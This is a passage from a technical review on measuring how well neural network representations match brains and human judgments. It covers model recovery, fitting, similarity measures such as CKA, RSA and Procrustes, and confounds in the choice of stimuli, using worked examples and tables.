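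Artificial choices generated from the adjusted P will therefore reflect little of P's original arrangement. When the comparison is rerun from the original networks, P again needs a large adjustment, estimated from a limited number of noisy choices, while Q needs only a small one. The fitting method adds to P's disadvantage by penalising large departures from a network's original arrangement. As a result, Q can predict the choices generated from P better than P does.

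In the simulations, the distance tables of most pairs of networks correlated at between 0.2 and 0.5 before fitting. Fitting moved them all towards a common arrangement, close to that of a model built directly from the human choices. The hardest networks to recover were those whose distance tables changed most in the fit and those whose fitted activity spread over many directions. Recovery didn't improve when Avitan and Golan cut every network down to 500 directions, so differences in the number of units were not the cause.

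The accuracies on real human choices show the same squeeze. Guessing would give 33%.

| Network | No fitting | One weight per unit | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (transformer, image labels) | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 (images and captions) | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| DINOv2 (transformer, no labels) | 41.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional, image labels) | 45.7% | 50.8% | 55.6% |
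| Inception-ResNet-v2 (convolutional, image labels) | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |

The vision transformer leads CLIP by almost six points without fitting, but the two are level when a full matrix is fitted, which has more than a million adjustable numbers for a layer of 1,024 units. Across all 20 networks, the gap between best and worst shrinks from 17 points to 9. A researcher who picked the method by its accuracy would always use the full matrix, and would lose much of the information that tells the networks apart.

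Testing on held-out photographs guards against a fit that has memorised noise. It doesn't help tell the adjusted networks apart, because too many of them make accurate predictions for new photographs.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

A model with the wrong mechanism can do very well on held-out data, which usually come from the same source as the data used for fitting. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) demonstrated this in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* with a simulated zebrafish larva. The simulation includes a body, water, eyes and a small circuit that makes the fish turn and swim with a moving pattern. Because the circuit is a program, all its connections are known.

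A language model wrote and revised hundreds of candidate programs for predicting the activity of 36 units in the circuit. The team trained the candidates on three patterns of visual motion and held out a fourth. On new recordings of the three familiar patterns, the best candidate's error was almost ten times smaller than that of established forecasting methods, but its performance dropped sharply on the fourth. It also got the circuit's internal connections wrong. In the real circuit, an early group of neurons drives a later one, but the candidate made little use of the early group and had the later neurons driving each other.

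The team then ran the search again with a wiring diagram showing which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. The best model from this search performed far better on the fourth pattern. The search also inferred the strengths and signs of the connections, and the model's error in describing how the neurons affect one another was more than 30 times smaller.

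A true model can also score poorly because the comparison leaves out something the model needs. When Lueckmann and colleagues withheld the visual input from the circuit's own equations, the equations predicted activity worse than a rule that carried the recent average forward. Without the input, the predicted activity died away, while in the fish the moving pattern kept it going.

Interpretability researchers have one advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every connection in an artificial network, but they rarely have a wiring diagram for the human side of the comparison. The simulation was also small, free of noise and fully recorded, so it shows that wiring information can make a failing search succeed under good conditions, but not how much it would help with real recordings.

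### Stricter tests and their costs

The simplest remedy is to allow less fitting. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, recovery improved when they replaced the full matrix with a single weight per unit, and again when they removed fitting altogether, but predictions of human choices got worse at each step. A strict comparison can also reject a good model for a superficial reason. A network might have learned the same features as people, but from photographs in which those features were more or less common than in daily life. Storrs and colleagues describe this as having the right features in the wrong proportions, and their trained networks' scores more than doubled when fitting corrected the proportions. How much fitting to allow depends on which differences between systems the measure should ignore, given the claim being tested.

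Thobani and colleagues suggested in 2025 using differences between real brains to decide how flexible the translation between a model and a brain should be. Responses differ between animals, so even two members of the same species need some translation. Their proposal, called inter-animal transforms, is to find the strictest kind of translation that still maps one animal's responses onto another's, and to allow only that kind for models. As Höfling and colleagues put it, the aim is a measure that is specific enough without being prohibitively strict. The method needs recordings from several animals given the same stimuli, and the appropriate kind of translation may differ between brain regions.

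The NeuroAI Turing Test of Feather and colleagues uses the brain-to-brain ceiling as its pass mark. Researchers compute a distance between every pair of brains, and between the model and each brain. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A complete model of an organism must also pass on behaviour. Researchers can use any distance measure, though Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest one that suits the scientific question.

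The test gives models a definite target, whereas rankings only show which model is ahead. Some models clearly miss that target. In a frontal area of the primate brain, for example, the best models fall far below the score between animals. But the test is easier to pass when there are few brains or the recordings are poor, because differences are then harder to detect. Storrs and colleagues used a form of test that avoids this problem by requiring evidence that a difference is smaller than a stated margin. Another weakness is that, in Höfling and colleagues' results, a model can beat the brain-to-brain score in V1 while leaving 83% of the variance unexplained, so passing is weak evidence that the model works like V1. They suggest that the higher of their two ceilings, the one based on averaging, may be a more meaningful target.

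Another objection is that a ceiling based on other brains reflects only what people have in common, under whatever translation the measure allows. Suppose that some people add numbers by talking to themselves and others by picturing a number line. Both computations are real and can be equally reliable, but they produce different activity in the scanner, so activity in one group's brains doesn't predict the corresponding activity in the other's. The brain-to-brain score will be low, and a model that can't add in either way might reach it. A model that adds exactly as one of the groups does would match that group's brains but not the rest.

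Researchers can at least gauge how much this might matter by comparing how reliably one person's responses repeat across sessions with how well they predict other people's. The gap between the two scores is activity that the ceiling leaves out. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that people often use different strategies in higher-order thinking. They suggest that if a model is meant to explain this variation, its copies could also be required to differ from one another as individuals do. They also recommend measures that pick out what individuals share, which help in studying the common part but don't answer the objection about the rest. The objection is strongest for abstract concepts, where people's private ways of thinking probably differ more than their early visual processing does.

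Höfling and colleagues address this by comparing many regions at once. They score how well one person's V1 matches each of the 19 regions in another person. These 19 scores form V1's alignment pattern. Each region had a different pattern, which was very stable from person to person. A model layer also has an alignment pattern, which should look like V1's if the layer really resembles V1. In particular, a good model of V1 shouldn't predict later visual areas as well as it predicts V1, because those areas respond to more complex features.

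Every model scored below the level of agreement between people on this test. The test distinguished several models that had tied on the ordinary score, and the V-JEPA 2 models, which had led the ranking, were no longer competitive for most regions. The method needs recordings from many regions in each person, and it builds its patterns from the same similarity scores whose weaknesses prompted it. As an outside check, the team compared the patterns with anatomical connections measured in 1,065 people and found better-than-chance agreement in 6 of the 19 regions.

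### A recovery test for a language model

Researchers can run the same check on claims about language models before drawing a conclusion. Suppose a researcher finds that the distances among 60 animal words in one layer of a language model correlate at 0.6 with people's ratings of how similar the animals are. The researcher wants to say that the layer arranges animals as people do.

The test starts with a list of rival accounts, each specific enough to produce its own distance table. The layer might group animals by biological class, so that all mammals are close together. It might instead place animals close together when they are similar in body size, or when their names often appear near each other in text. An untrained copy of the network also belongs on the list, given how well random weights did after some fitting in the study by Storrs and colleagues.

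For each account, the researcher then builds artificial layers that follow only that account. These should have as many units and cover as many words as the real layer, with enough unrelated variation added that an artificial layer matches its own account only about as well as the real layer matches its best one. Without this variation, the test will be far too easy. If the original analysis picked the best of 32 layers or fitted any weights, the simulation has to do the same, because those steps can make a wrong account fit best.

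Running the full analysis on 100 artificial layers of each kind gives a table of right and wrong verdicts. The numbers here are invented, and the table omits some of the rival models for brevity.

| Account that produced the layer | Verdict: people's ratings | Verdict: biological class | Verdict: body size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| Biological class | 36 | 58 | 6 |
| Body size | 12 | 6 | 82 |

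The analysis is right 212 times out of 300, or 71%, but that average obscures its weak performance on the most important comparison, between people's ratings and biological class. The verdict "people's ratings" comes up 72 times when it is true and 36 times when the layer only tracks biological class, so it only doubles the odds of the first account over the second. It multiplies the odds of people's ratings over body size by six. The researcher could fairly say that the evidence counts against body size but barely separates a human-like arrangement from one based on biological class.

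A researcher who wants to know which of several language models is most like people can follow Avitan and Golan's steps almost unchanged, generating artificial human ratings from each model in turn. Their simulations would take nine or ten days on eight graphics processors, but a study of 60 words would take much less time.

The real layer may follow an account that nobody listed. Avitan and Golan point out that a trustworthy comparison must be able to recover the truth from a closed list, but that this isn't sufficient, because in real research the truth is never on the list. Han and colleagues' harder test suggests a partial check, which is to leave the true account out of the candidates and see which one the analysis selects. If the analysis regularly selects "people's ratings" for layers built from word co-occurrence when co-occurrence isn't an option, the researcher knows that the same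 result for the real layer could come from a similar omission.

Researchers can do all of this before collecting any ratings, while the words are still easy to change. In the invented example, the two accounts that the analysis confuses would agree about dogs, cats and sparrows. They might disagree about whales, which are mammals but may be rated as closer to sharks than to dogs. Bats and penguins could also help separate the accounts. The researcher can swap in some of these animals, run the simulation again and see whether the 36 comes down.

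## Choosing a similarity measure

Every similarity measure ignores some differences between systems, and what a high score supports depends on which differences those are. RSA and CKA scores stay the same when a network's units are listed in a different order, which is sensible because the order is arbitrary. Other omissions matter more. Canonical correlation can give a perfect score to two systems even when the distances between stimuli are quite different in each. CKA can give a perfect score to two systems whose units have no counterparts in each other.

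An invariance of a similarity measure is a change that leaves its score the same. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues orders the common invariances from narrow to broad. The narrowest is reordering the units. Rotation is broader, because it blends the units' activity while keeping every straight-line distance and angle between stimuli. Invertible linear maps are broader still, because they can also stretch some directions and shrink others in a way another linear map can undo. Most measures are also invariant to overall scale, so doubling all of a network's activity doesn't change the score.

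Researchers disagree about which transformations of a representation a similarity measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues, who adapted canonical correlation for neural networks, argued for ignoring every invertible linear map, because the next layer could undo such a map without altering the network's behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such maps do affect training, and that when a layer has more units than there are stimuli, ignoring them makes almost any two representations count as the same. They preferred to ignore only rotation and overall scale. But rotation can matter too. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis runs between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and rotating these would destroy the meaning of the axes.

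### Seven measures and the claims they can bear

Procrustes distance rotates one system's responses until they lie as close as possible to the other's, and measures the gap that remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F$$

Here $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. Researchers often scale both systems to the same overall size first, and some convert the distance to an angle.

Canonical correlation finds the weighted sum of one system's units and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the average of these correlations, so a direction with very little variance counts as much as the one with the most.

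Unit matching pairs each unit in one system with a unit in the other and averages the correlations within pairs. If the systems have different numbers of units, a version called soft matching can divide a unit's weight among several units in the other system.

Measures of shared nearest neighbours list the few stimuli closest to each stimulus in each system and score how much the lists overlap. If a dog's three nearest neighbours are a wolf, a fox and a cat in one system and a wolf, a fox and a sheep in the other, the lists share two of the four animals named, an overlap (known as Jaccard similarity) of 0.5.

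| Measure | What it ignores | Claim that a high score can support |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, straight-line distances | Rotation, overall scale | Both systems arrange the stimuli alike |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale | The largest differences among the stimuli match |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, and overall scale if equalised first | Both arrange the stimuli alike, in smaller directions too |
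| Canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map | Weighted sums of units can extract the same information from both |
| Linear predictivity, no penalty | Any invertible linear map of the predicting system | One system contains the other's information in linear form |
| Unit matching | Order of units, overall scale | Individual units have counterparts |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Rotation, overall scale, and distances beyond the nearest few | Both put the same stimuli close together |

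The entry for RSA depends on the choice of distance. Correlation distance subtracts each response pattern's average over the units, and a rotation can change that average, so it can also change the distances. Comparing only the rank order of the distances makes RSA less strict, because stretching the distances has no effect if their order stays the same.

The table covers three of the five claims about dogs. Canonical correlation and linear predictivity give evidence about what an observer could read out of the network. RSA, CKA, Procrustes distance and shared neighbours give evidence about how the network places dogs relative to other things. Unit matching gives evidence about whether the network has the same features as people. None of the seven measures can show that a network uses "dog" as people do, or that it shares an algorithm with the brain, because they all use activity alone.

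The human data may narrow the choice further. People's similarity ratings give only a table of similarities, without the responses of individual units. RSA, CKA and shared neighbours can use this table directly, but unit matching needs recordings from neurons or voxels, or some other set of dimensions for the human side. A study based on ratings alone therefore can't show that a network's dog unit has a counterpart in people.

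### A large shared feature and a small private one

Suppose a region of a person's brain and a layer of a network each have two units, and both respond to the same photographs of animals. In each system, one unit tracks the animal's size and has a variance of 9, and the other has a variance of 1. The person's second unit tracks whether the animal is tame, and the network's tracks which way the animal is facing. The three properties are uncorrelated across the photographs.

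The only covariance between the systems comes from size, so linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{9^2}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{9^2+1^2}}=\frac{81}{82}\approx 0.99$$

The network's units predict the person's size unit perfectly and the tameness unit not at all. The size unit's variance is 9 out of the region's total of 10, so the network predicts 0.90 of the total variance. If a researcher instead scores each of the person's units separately and averages the scores, linear predictivity is 0.50. The two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, which also average 0.50.

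All of these figures are correct, even though the network contains no information about tameness. CKA obscures this gap the most because it squares the variances. If the variances are reversed, so that the shared feature has a variance of 1 and the private features have a variance of 9, CKA falls to 1/82, or 0.01, and the share of variance predicted falls to 0.10, but the mean canonical correlation is still 0.50. The mean canonical correlation reflects how many features the systems share, while CKA reflects how much variance the shared features have. CKA's dependence on variance is a problem for anyone studying a subtle concept, since easily learned features often take up most of a network's variance.

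### Two features rotated by 45 degrees

Now take a network with one unit that responds to dogs and one that responds to staircases. The two are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A second network contains the same information, but blends it:

$$u=\frac{\text{dog}+\text{staircase}}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad v=\frac{\text{dog}-\text{staircase}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is a 45-degree rotation, which leaves the distances between photographs unchanged, so CKA is exactly 1. Linear predictivity is also 1, because each network linearly predicts the other without error. But the dog unit correlates at only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with its best match in the second network. With 16 features blended equally, that correlation would fall to 0.25.

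Whether this matters depends on how the activity is used. A layer that takes weighted sums can recover "dog" from either network. But switching off the dog unit in the first network removes the dog signal and leaves the staircase signal intact, while switching off $u$ in the second removes half of each signal. No CKA or linear predictivity score, however high, can support the claim that a network has a dog unit like a neuron in a monkey's brain.

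### How far the measures disagree

Different similarity measures rank models inconsistently, as Soni, Srivastava and colleagues found in *Conclusions about neural network to brain alignment are profoundly impacted by the similarity measure*, a preprint they first posted in 2024 and updated in July 2026.

Ahlert and colleagues compared 80 vision models on 69 alignment metrics from Brain-Score and found that the average correlation between metrics was only 0.198. In a separate comparison of 42 models, scores on the odd-one-out task agreed better with metrics for V1 than with other behavioural metrics. These figures overstate the effect of the similarity formula, because the metrics also differ in their stimuli, brain areas and tasks. The ranking of models also depends on how the metrics are combined. When the team averaged each model's ranks instead of its raw scores, the new order correlated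 with the benchmark's own at just 0.47.

Cloos, Li and colleagues examined the similarity formulas more directly in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. For each of five sets of recordings from experiments on monkeys, they generated artificial data by starting with random numbers in the same format and adjusting them step by step until a chosen similarity score with the recordings was close to 1. As the score rose, they checked how well a linear classifier could read the monkey's task from the artificial data. In two of the experiments, for example, the monkey had to attend to either the colour or the direction of some moving dots, and they tested whether the classifier could identify which one.

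They found no general threshold for a good score. In a recording from prefrontal cortex, the artificial data became about as informative as the neurons at scores that ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. The threshold also varied between recordings. For the angular version of Procrustes distance, rescaled so that 1 is perfect, a score above 0.5 was enough in prefrontal cortex, but it had to exceed 0.8 in the frontal eye field, a region that helps direct the gaze. When they optimised the data for CKA in the frontal eye field, the score approached 1 while the data still contained less information about the task than the neurons did. The same happened with linear regression when they didn't test it on held-out data, and with some penalty settings even when they did.

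The explanation lies in the order in which the artificial data picked up the recording's principal components, which are its directions of variation, ranked by size. Optimising CKA captured the largest first and the small ones only when the score was nearly perfect, whereas optimising angular Procrustes captured small ones much earlier. Cloos and colleagues also derived what happens to a score when noise of equal variance replaces one component, number $k$, of a recording. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance of component $i$, the score against the original recording is approximately

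$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \cos\theta\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

where $\theta$ is the Procrustes angle. With variances of 9 and 1 and noise in place of the smaller component, these give 81/82 and 9/10, as in the example of the tame animals.

Researchers can use the same method to check whether CKA is sensitive to a particular concept. They replace the direction that carries the concept in the human data with noise of the same variance, then compute CKA between the altered data and the original. If the result is 0.99, a CKA of 0.99 between the network and the human data is no evidence that the network has that concept.

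Some measures are also stricter than others. In the frontal eye field data, an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed a high CKA score and an even higher score on unpenalised regression, but high CKA and regression scores were compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Procrustes is therefore the safer choice when low-variance directions matter. However, the experiment used random numbers tuned to raise a score, which are not much like a trained network, and the order in which components appear depends partly on the tuning method. The experiment shows that high scores can arise this way, but not how often they do in real models.

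### The search for a best measure

A benchmark could show which measure to trust if we knew how similar its networks really were. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) approached this in *ReSi* by training networks whose relations to one another they could control. Two of their six tests check whether representations differ more when the networks' outputs do. The other four rely on how the team built or trained the networks. In one, some networks learned from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones, and a good measure should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The benchmark covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs, such as graphs of citations between papers.

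No measure did best across language, vision and graphs. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, was the best overall choice for vision. How the data were prepared also affected the scores. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first equalise the overall size of the two representations. On the random-label test with BERT, an older language model, the version that equalises size scored 0.49 and the other scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

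Another ReSi test comes closer to a question about concepts. The team planted shortcuts in the training data that gave away the correct label, reliably for some networks and unreliably for others. A useful measure should distinguish networks that learned to rely on the shortcut from those that didn't. For an image network, RSA and CKA did this perfectly. For BERT, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, RSA scored 0.47 and CKA 0.38, and the best measures, which compare neighbours, reached only 0.64. In this case at least, the top-ranked measure for language was poor at telling apart models that relied on different features. Five of the six ReSi tests use only a network's final hidden layer, the sixth compares the layers within one network, and none involves brains or human ratings. ReSi's rankings are therefore a weak reason to adopt the top-ranked measure, though they do show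 why it is worth testing a measure on the question at hand.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, judged measures by a different standard, how well they separate families of models. They grouped 35 vision models, all trained on the same photographs, by architecture and type of training. For each measure they computed d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. RSA scored 3.95, CKA 3.91, soft matching 3.59, Procrustes 2.96 and linear predictivity 2.09. Two forms of canonical correlation scored lowest, at 1.55 and 1.02. Among the methods that translate one system into the other, those that allowed more freedom in the translation separated the families less well. Wu and colleagues found a similar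 pattern when they used the measures to distinguish regions of visual cortex in fMRI recordings from four people.

Separating families of networks is a reasonable test of a measure for someone asking which kind of network resembles the brain, but it is less suitable for claims about concepts. If a convolutional network and a transformer both represent dogs, a researcher may want a measure that scores them as similar despite their different designs. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes judging measures by whether they give lower similarity scores to models that behave differently. This standard is more reliable when models behave differently than when they behave alike. Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey that different outputs imply different representations at some layer, unless the final classification step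 is responsible. Similar outputs imply much less, because two networks can give the same answers using different representations.

### Networks that match but differ inside

The rotated dog and staircase units are an idealised case. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They trained 20 small convolutional networks in the ordinary way, each from a different random seed, and compared the responses of the 800 units that feed the final classification step. They then trained 20 more with an extra term in the training objective, which pulled together the responses of units that preferred the same digit and pushed apart the rest. Units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits in varying degrees, while those in the modified networks each responded sharply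 to one digit.

The usual measures did not detect the change. Each figure below is a similarity to the ordinary networks, averaged over the 20 seeds.

- **CKA:** 0.976 for the ordinary networks and 0.976 for the specialised ones.
- **RSA:** 0.958 and 0.961.
- **Procrustes:** 0.950 and 0.941, which is not a significant difference.
- **Organisation of the units:** 0.958 and 0.502.

The two kinds of network recognised 98.6% and 98.3% of ordinary test digits. Over the three strongest levels of blur, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% and the specialised ones 28.2%. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences at individual levels of blur were not, and at the mildest level the specialised networks were very slightly ahead. The specialised networks also relied on sets of units that overlapped less between digits, though this is close to what the extra training term was designed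 to produce. The experiment is strong evidence that CKA and RSA can miss a large change in how a network divides processing among its units, but weaker evidence that the change affects behaviour.

The measures were somewhat sensitive to the extra term. When the team made it five times stronger, CKA with the ordinary network fell to 0.936 and RSA to 0.897, while the similarity of unit organisation fell to 0.284.

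#### Comparing the units instead of the stimuli

Bertram and colleagues use what they call an encoding manifold to measure how units are organised. It compares the columns of the activity matrix, whereas RSA compares the rows. Each unit is a point, placed according to how it responds to the stimuli. Units with similar responses lie close together, so a population of specialists forms separate clusters, while units with graded preferences form a continuous cloud.

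The method breaks the responses down into a few basic patterns and describes each unit as a mixture of them. It then links each unit to its near neighbours and arranges the whole population by these links. For the retina, it produces clusters that match the known types of ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. For the primary visual cortex of mice, where nobody has found distinct types, it produces a continuous cloud.

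Two such clouds can contain different numbers of units with no known correspondence. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance handles this by searching for the soft pairing of units that best preserves the distances within each cloud:

$$\mathrm{GW}=\sqrt{\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\left|C_{ii'}-D_{jj'}\right|^2\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}}$$

Here $C_{ii'}$ is the distance between units $i$ and $i'$ in one system, $D_{jj'}$ is the distance between units $j$ and $j'$ in the other, and $\pi_{ij}$ is how strongly the pairing links unit $i$ to unit $j$. The similarity scores of 0.958 and 0.502 come from a rescaled version of this distance, where 1 means the clouds have the same shape.

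In recordings from real neurons, Bertram and colleagues compared the full population with samples of about 100 neurons, some spread evenly across the manifold and others drawn from ten tight groups. In mouse primary visual cortex, the RSA score against the full population was 0.91 for the even sample and 0.93 for the grouped one, even though the grouped sample left out much of the variety among the neurons. The Gromov–Wasserstein comparison did distinguish the two kinds of sample across the settings they tested.

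The remedy is itself invariant to what the units respond to, because it compares only the distances among units within each system. Ten clusters of units for ten digits would match ten equally spaced clusters for ten kinds of tree. Even the dog and staircase units would match their rotated versions if we applied the distance directly to their responses, since both networks have two uncorrelated units of equal variance. A high score therefore supports the claim that two systems divide work among their units in a similar way, but not that either has a unit for dogs. A researcher would still need unit matching to show that. Bertram and colleagues did not include a unit-matching measure among the eight they compared with their own, so it is unclear whether an existing measure would have detected the specialists just as well.

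Bertram and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used a shallow network and changed it in only one way, which sharpened the units' responses and altered their connections at the same time. They have not yet tested the distance by comparing a model and a brain whose circuits differ in known ways. Transformers are also difficult because they have no natural list of units. For an image transformer, the team treated every combination of an image patch and an internal dimension as a unit, which gave more than 150,000 candidates, and kept the 2,000 most active. A claim about a language model would involve a similar choice of units, which could affect the result.

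### Whether disagreement is a problem

The neuroscientist Alex Williams, who has helped develop several of these measures, argues in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that predictive and geometric measures test different things. A high regression score means that one system has the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means that both organise the information in the same way. On this view, we shouldn't expect the scores to agree. Williams adds that the measures are less varied than they seem, since many of them, like RSA and CKA, are closely related.

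Williams's argument accounts well for the example of the tame animals. The scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50 don't contradict one another, and together they give more information than any one of them would. The argument is less convincing as a defence of common practice. A researcher who concludes from one score that a network is "brain-like" has usually not said which question they are using the score to answer. A difference in questions also doesn't explain why equalising the size of two representations should move a score from 0.86 to 0.49, unless the researcher had a reason to think that size was irrelevant. Researchers can also easily try several of the dozens of available measures and report the most flattering result. They can avoid this by specifying the measure and the data preparation along with the claim, before they see any scores.

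*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani et al., 2025) proposes allowing only the strictest translation that works between real animals. This leaves researchers less to choose, and it suits claims about what members of a species have in common. Researchers still have to choose a measure that fits their claim. Someone who says that particular units correspond has to test those units, even if real brains match only after some blending of units.

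Wu and colleagues combine the measures instead of choosing one. They adapt similarity network fusion, a method from genetics for merging different kinds of data about the same patients. Each measure produces a table of similarities between every pair of systems, which the method turns into a graph with stronger links between more similar systems. It then updates each graph repeatedly, passing the average of the other measures' graphs through the links between each system and its five nearest neighbours. Links that appear under several measures persist, while weak links that appear under only one tend to fade. Finally, the method averages the updated graphs into a single table.

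The fused table separated families of vision models with a d′ of 12.42, compared with 3.95 for RSA. It separated regions of visual cortex with a d′ of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single measure. A plain average of the measures did much worse. The fused scores also grouped all the self-supervised models, which learn without labels, whether convolutional networks or transformers. *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier short version of the work, reported that fusion split visual cortex into an early group, V1 to V4, and a group of later areas, in line with known anatomy.

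Some of the improvement may come from the updates themselves rather than from combining measures. Repeatedly passing similarities through near neighbours tends to make clusters tighter and farther apart, and neither the single measures nor the plain average was updated this way. Running the same updates on one measure alone would show how much the combination adds.

Fusion also makes it unclear which claim a score supports. Wu and colleagues say that it doesn't replace the individual measures, which researchers still need to find out what makes two systems similar. Fusion is useful for sorting many systems into groups, but for a claim about a human concept, a profile that keeps the scores separate is more informative. In the example of the tame animals, a researcher who saw a CKA of 0.99 beside a mean canonical correlation of 0.50 would have reason to look for a small feature that only one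 of the systems has.

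## Choosing stimuli and correcting for chance

A similarity score measures how similarly two systems respond to the stimuli a researcher chose. If every animal in the set is furry and every vehicle is shiny, a system that detects only shininess can match one that recognises animals, whichever measure the researcher uses. Some measures also give high scores to unrelated systems when there are few stimuli and many units.

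### Different features, same distances

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) tested whether RSA could expose a false match. It compared systems known to rely on different features.

In the simplest example from Dujmović and colleagues, each object is a point on a graph, described by two numbers. One system compares objects by the straight-line distance between their points, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. Birds cluster around (1, 8) and bicycles around (8, 1). These clusters are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin, so both systems separate them and the two distance tables correlate strongly. Dogs cluster around (1, 1) and aeroplanes around (8, 8). These clusters are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, so the system that uses angles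 cannot separate them and the correlation is low. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleadingly high correlation a mimic effect, and the change in correlation between sets of stimuli a modulation effect.

They found both effects in image classifiers. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, and others on copies of the photographs in which the position of a single added pixel indicated the category. The networks trained on the copies classified perfectly when the pixel was present and at about chance level when it was missing, so they relied almost entirely on the pixel. In one version, they positioned the pixels so that categories the ordinary network represented similarly had pixels close together. On images with the pixel, this version's RSA score with the ordinary network was close to the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when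 the pixel positions were unrelated to how the ordinary network arranged the categories.

The same method produced a match with a brain. The team added a small white patch to 3,200 images that macaques had been shown, positioning it according to the distances between categories in the animals' IT cortex. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched IT as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

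Real confounds are unlikely to copy a brain's distance table this closely, so in the last study the team placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of categories, not the brain data. Pixels for animate things were close together and far from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting networks matched human IT as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. Networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

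This last result is the most worrying for published work, because many real features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats are more like each other than like aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses any one of these could produce a similar distance table. But the false matches disappeared when the team tested the networks on images without the pixel or patch. The simulations show that a confound can produce a brain-like score, but they don't establish whether confounds produced the scores in earlier studies. Dujmović and colleagues say that establishing this would require identifying the actual confounds.

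Philosophers who take a holistic view of meaning would deny that these matches are false. They hold that what a state represents depends only on its relations to the system's other states, so two systems with the same distances between states have the same representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the distances vary with the stimuli. Even a holist would therefore have to say which stimuli a claim covers.

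### Dogs indoors and cows in fields

Suppose a researcher has 20 photographs of dogs, all taken indoors, and 20 of cows, all taken in fields. People group the photographs by animal, so the distance between two photographs is 0 if they show the same kind of animal and 1 if they show different kinds. A network groups them by background, so the distance is 0 for the same setting and 1 for different settings. The two distance tables are identical, although the network has no information about animals.

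Photographs that break the link between animal and background lower the correlation, but a few of them aren't enough.

| Photographs | Correlation between the distance tables |
|---|---|
| 20 dogs indoors, 20 cows in fields | 1 |
| 18 dogs indoors and 2 in fields, 18 cows in fields and 2 indoors | 0.63 |
| 10 dogs and 10 cows indoors, 10 dogs and 10 cows in fields | −0.03 |

The last row shows a crossed design, in which every animal appears equally often in every setting. The researcher can now also build one distance table for animals and another for settings, and see which one the network's table resembles. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems with tables of this kind, each built from a clear hypothesis.

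Testing on held-out photographs would not have revealed the problem if the new dogs were also indoors. But researchers can cross only the features they have thought of, and a photograph contains too many to cross them all. Photographs of cows indoors are also rare, and a network may respond oddly to them simply because it has seldom processed such images. Natural photographs of unusual scenes are safer than cut-and-paste ones, because the pasted edges can become a clue. For a claim about animals, the most important features to cross are those that go with animals in ordinary photographs, such as background, fur, colour and the animal's size in the frame.

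### The wider critique and the replies

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to the general claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision. Supporters point to the networks' accuracy on photographs and to how well they predict people's errors and the brain's responses. Bowers and colleagues object that good predictions on such datasets don't show which features produced them. They want modellers to explain the results of experiments that manipulate one variable at a time to test a hypothesis, as psychologists' experiments on vision usually do.

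Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a network that appeared to classify objects as well as people did until the experimenters kept each object's parts but swapped which was above and which was below. People changed their classifications, but the network did not. It had apparently learned the parts but not how they were related, as people had.

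The journal published the article with 29 commentaries. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended deep networks as a step towards a general modelling framework for psychology. They argued that the networks' high capacity lets researchers study the full range of human representations without neglecting individual psychological findings. Other commentators replied that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the approach. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) accepted much of the criticism and reported that the mismatch with human strategies was getting worse as networks grew larger and more accurate. It proposed training methods to correct the mismatch.

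The replies make a good case for continuing to build networks as models of vision. They are less helpful to someone defending a particular score, because a flexible framework can accommodate the hypothesis that a network uses backgrounds as easily as the hypothesis that it uses animals. To decide between these, the researcher still needs images that separate the animal from its usual background, such as dogs in fields.

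### Stimuli on which models disagree

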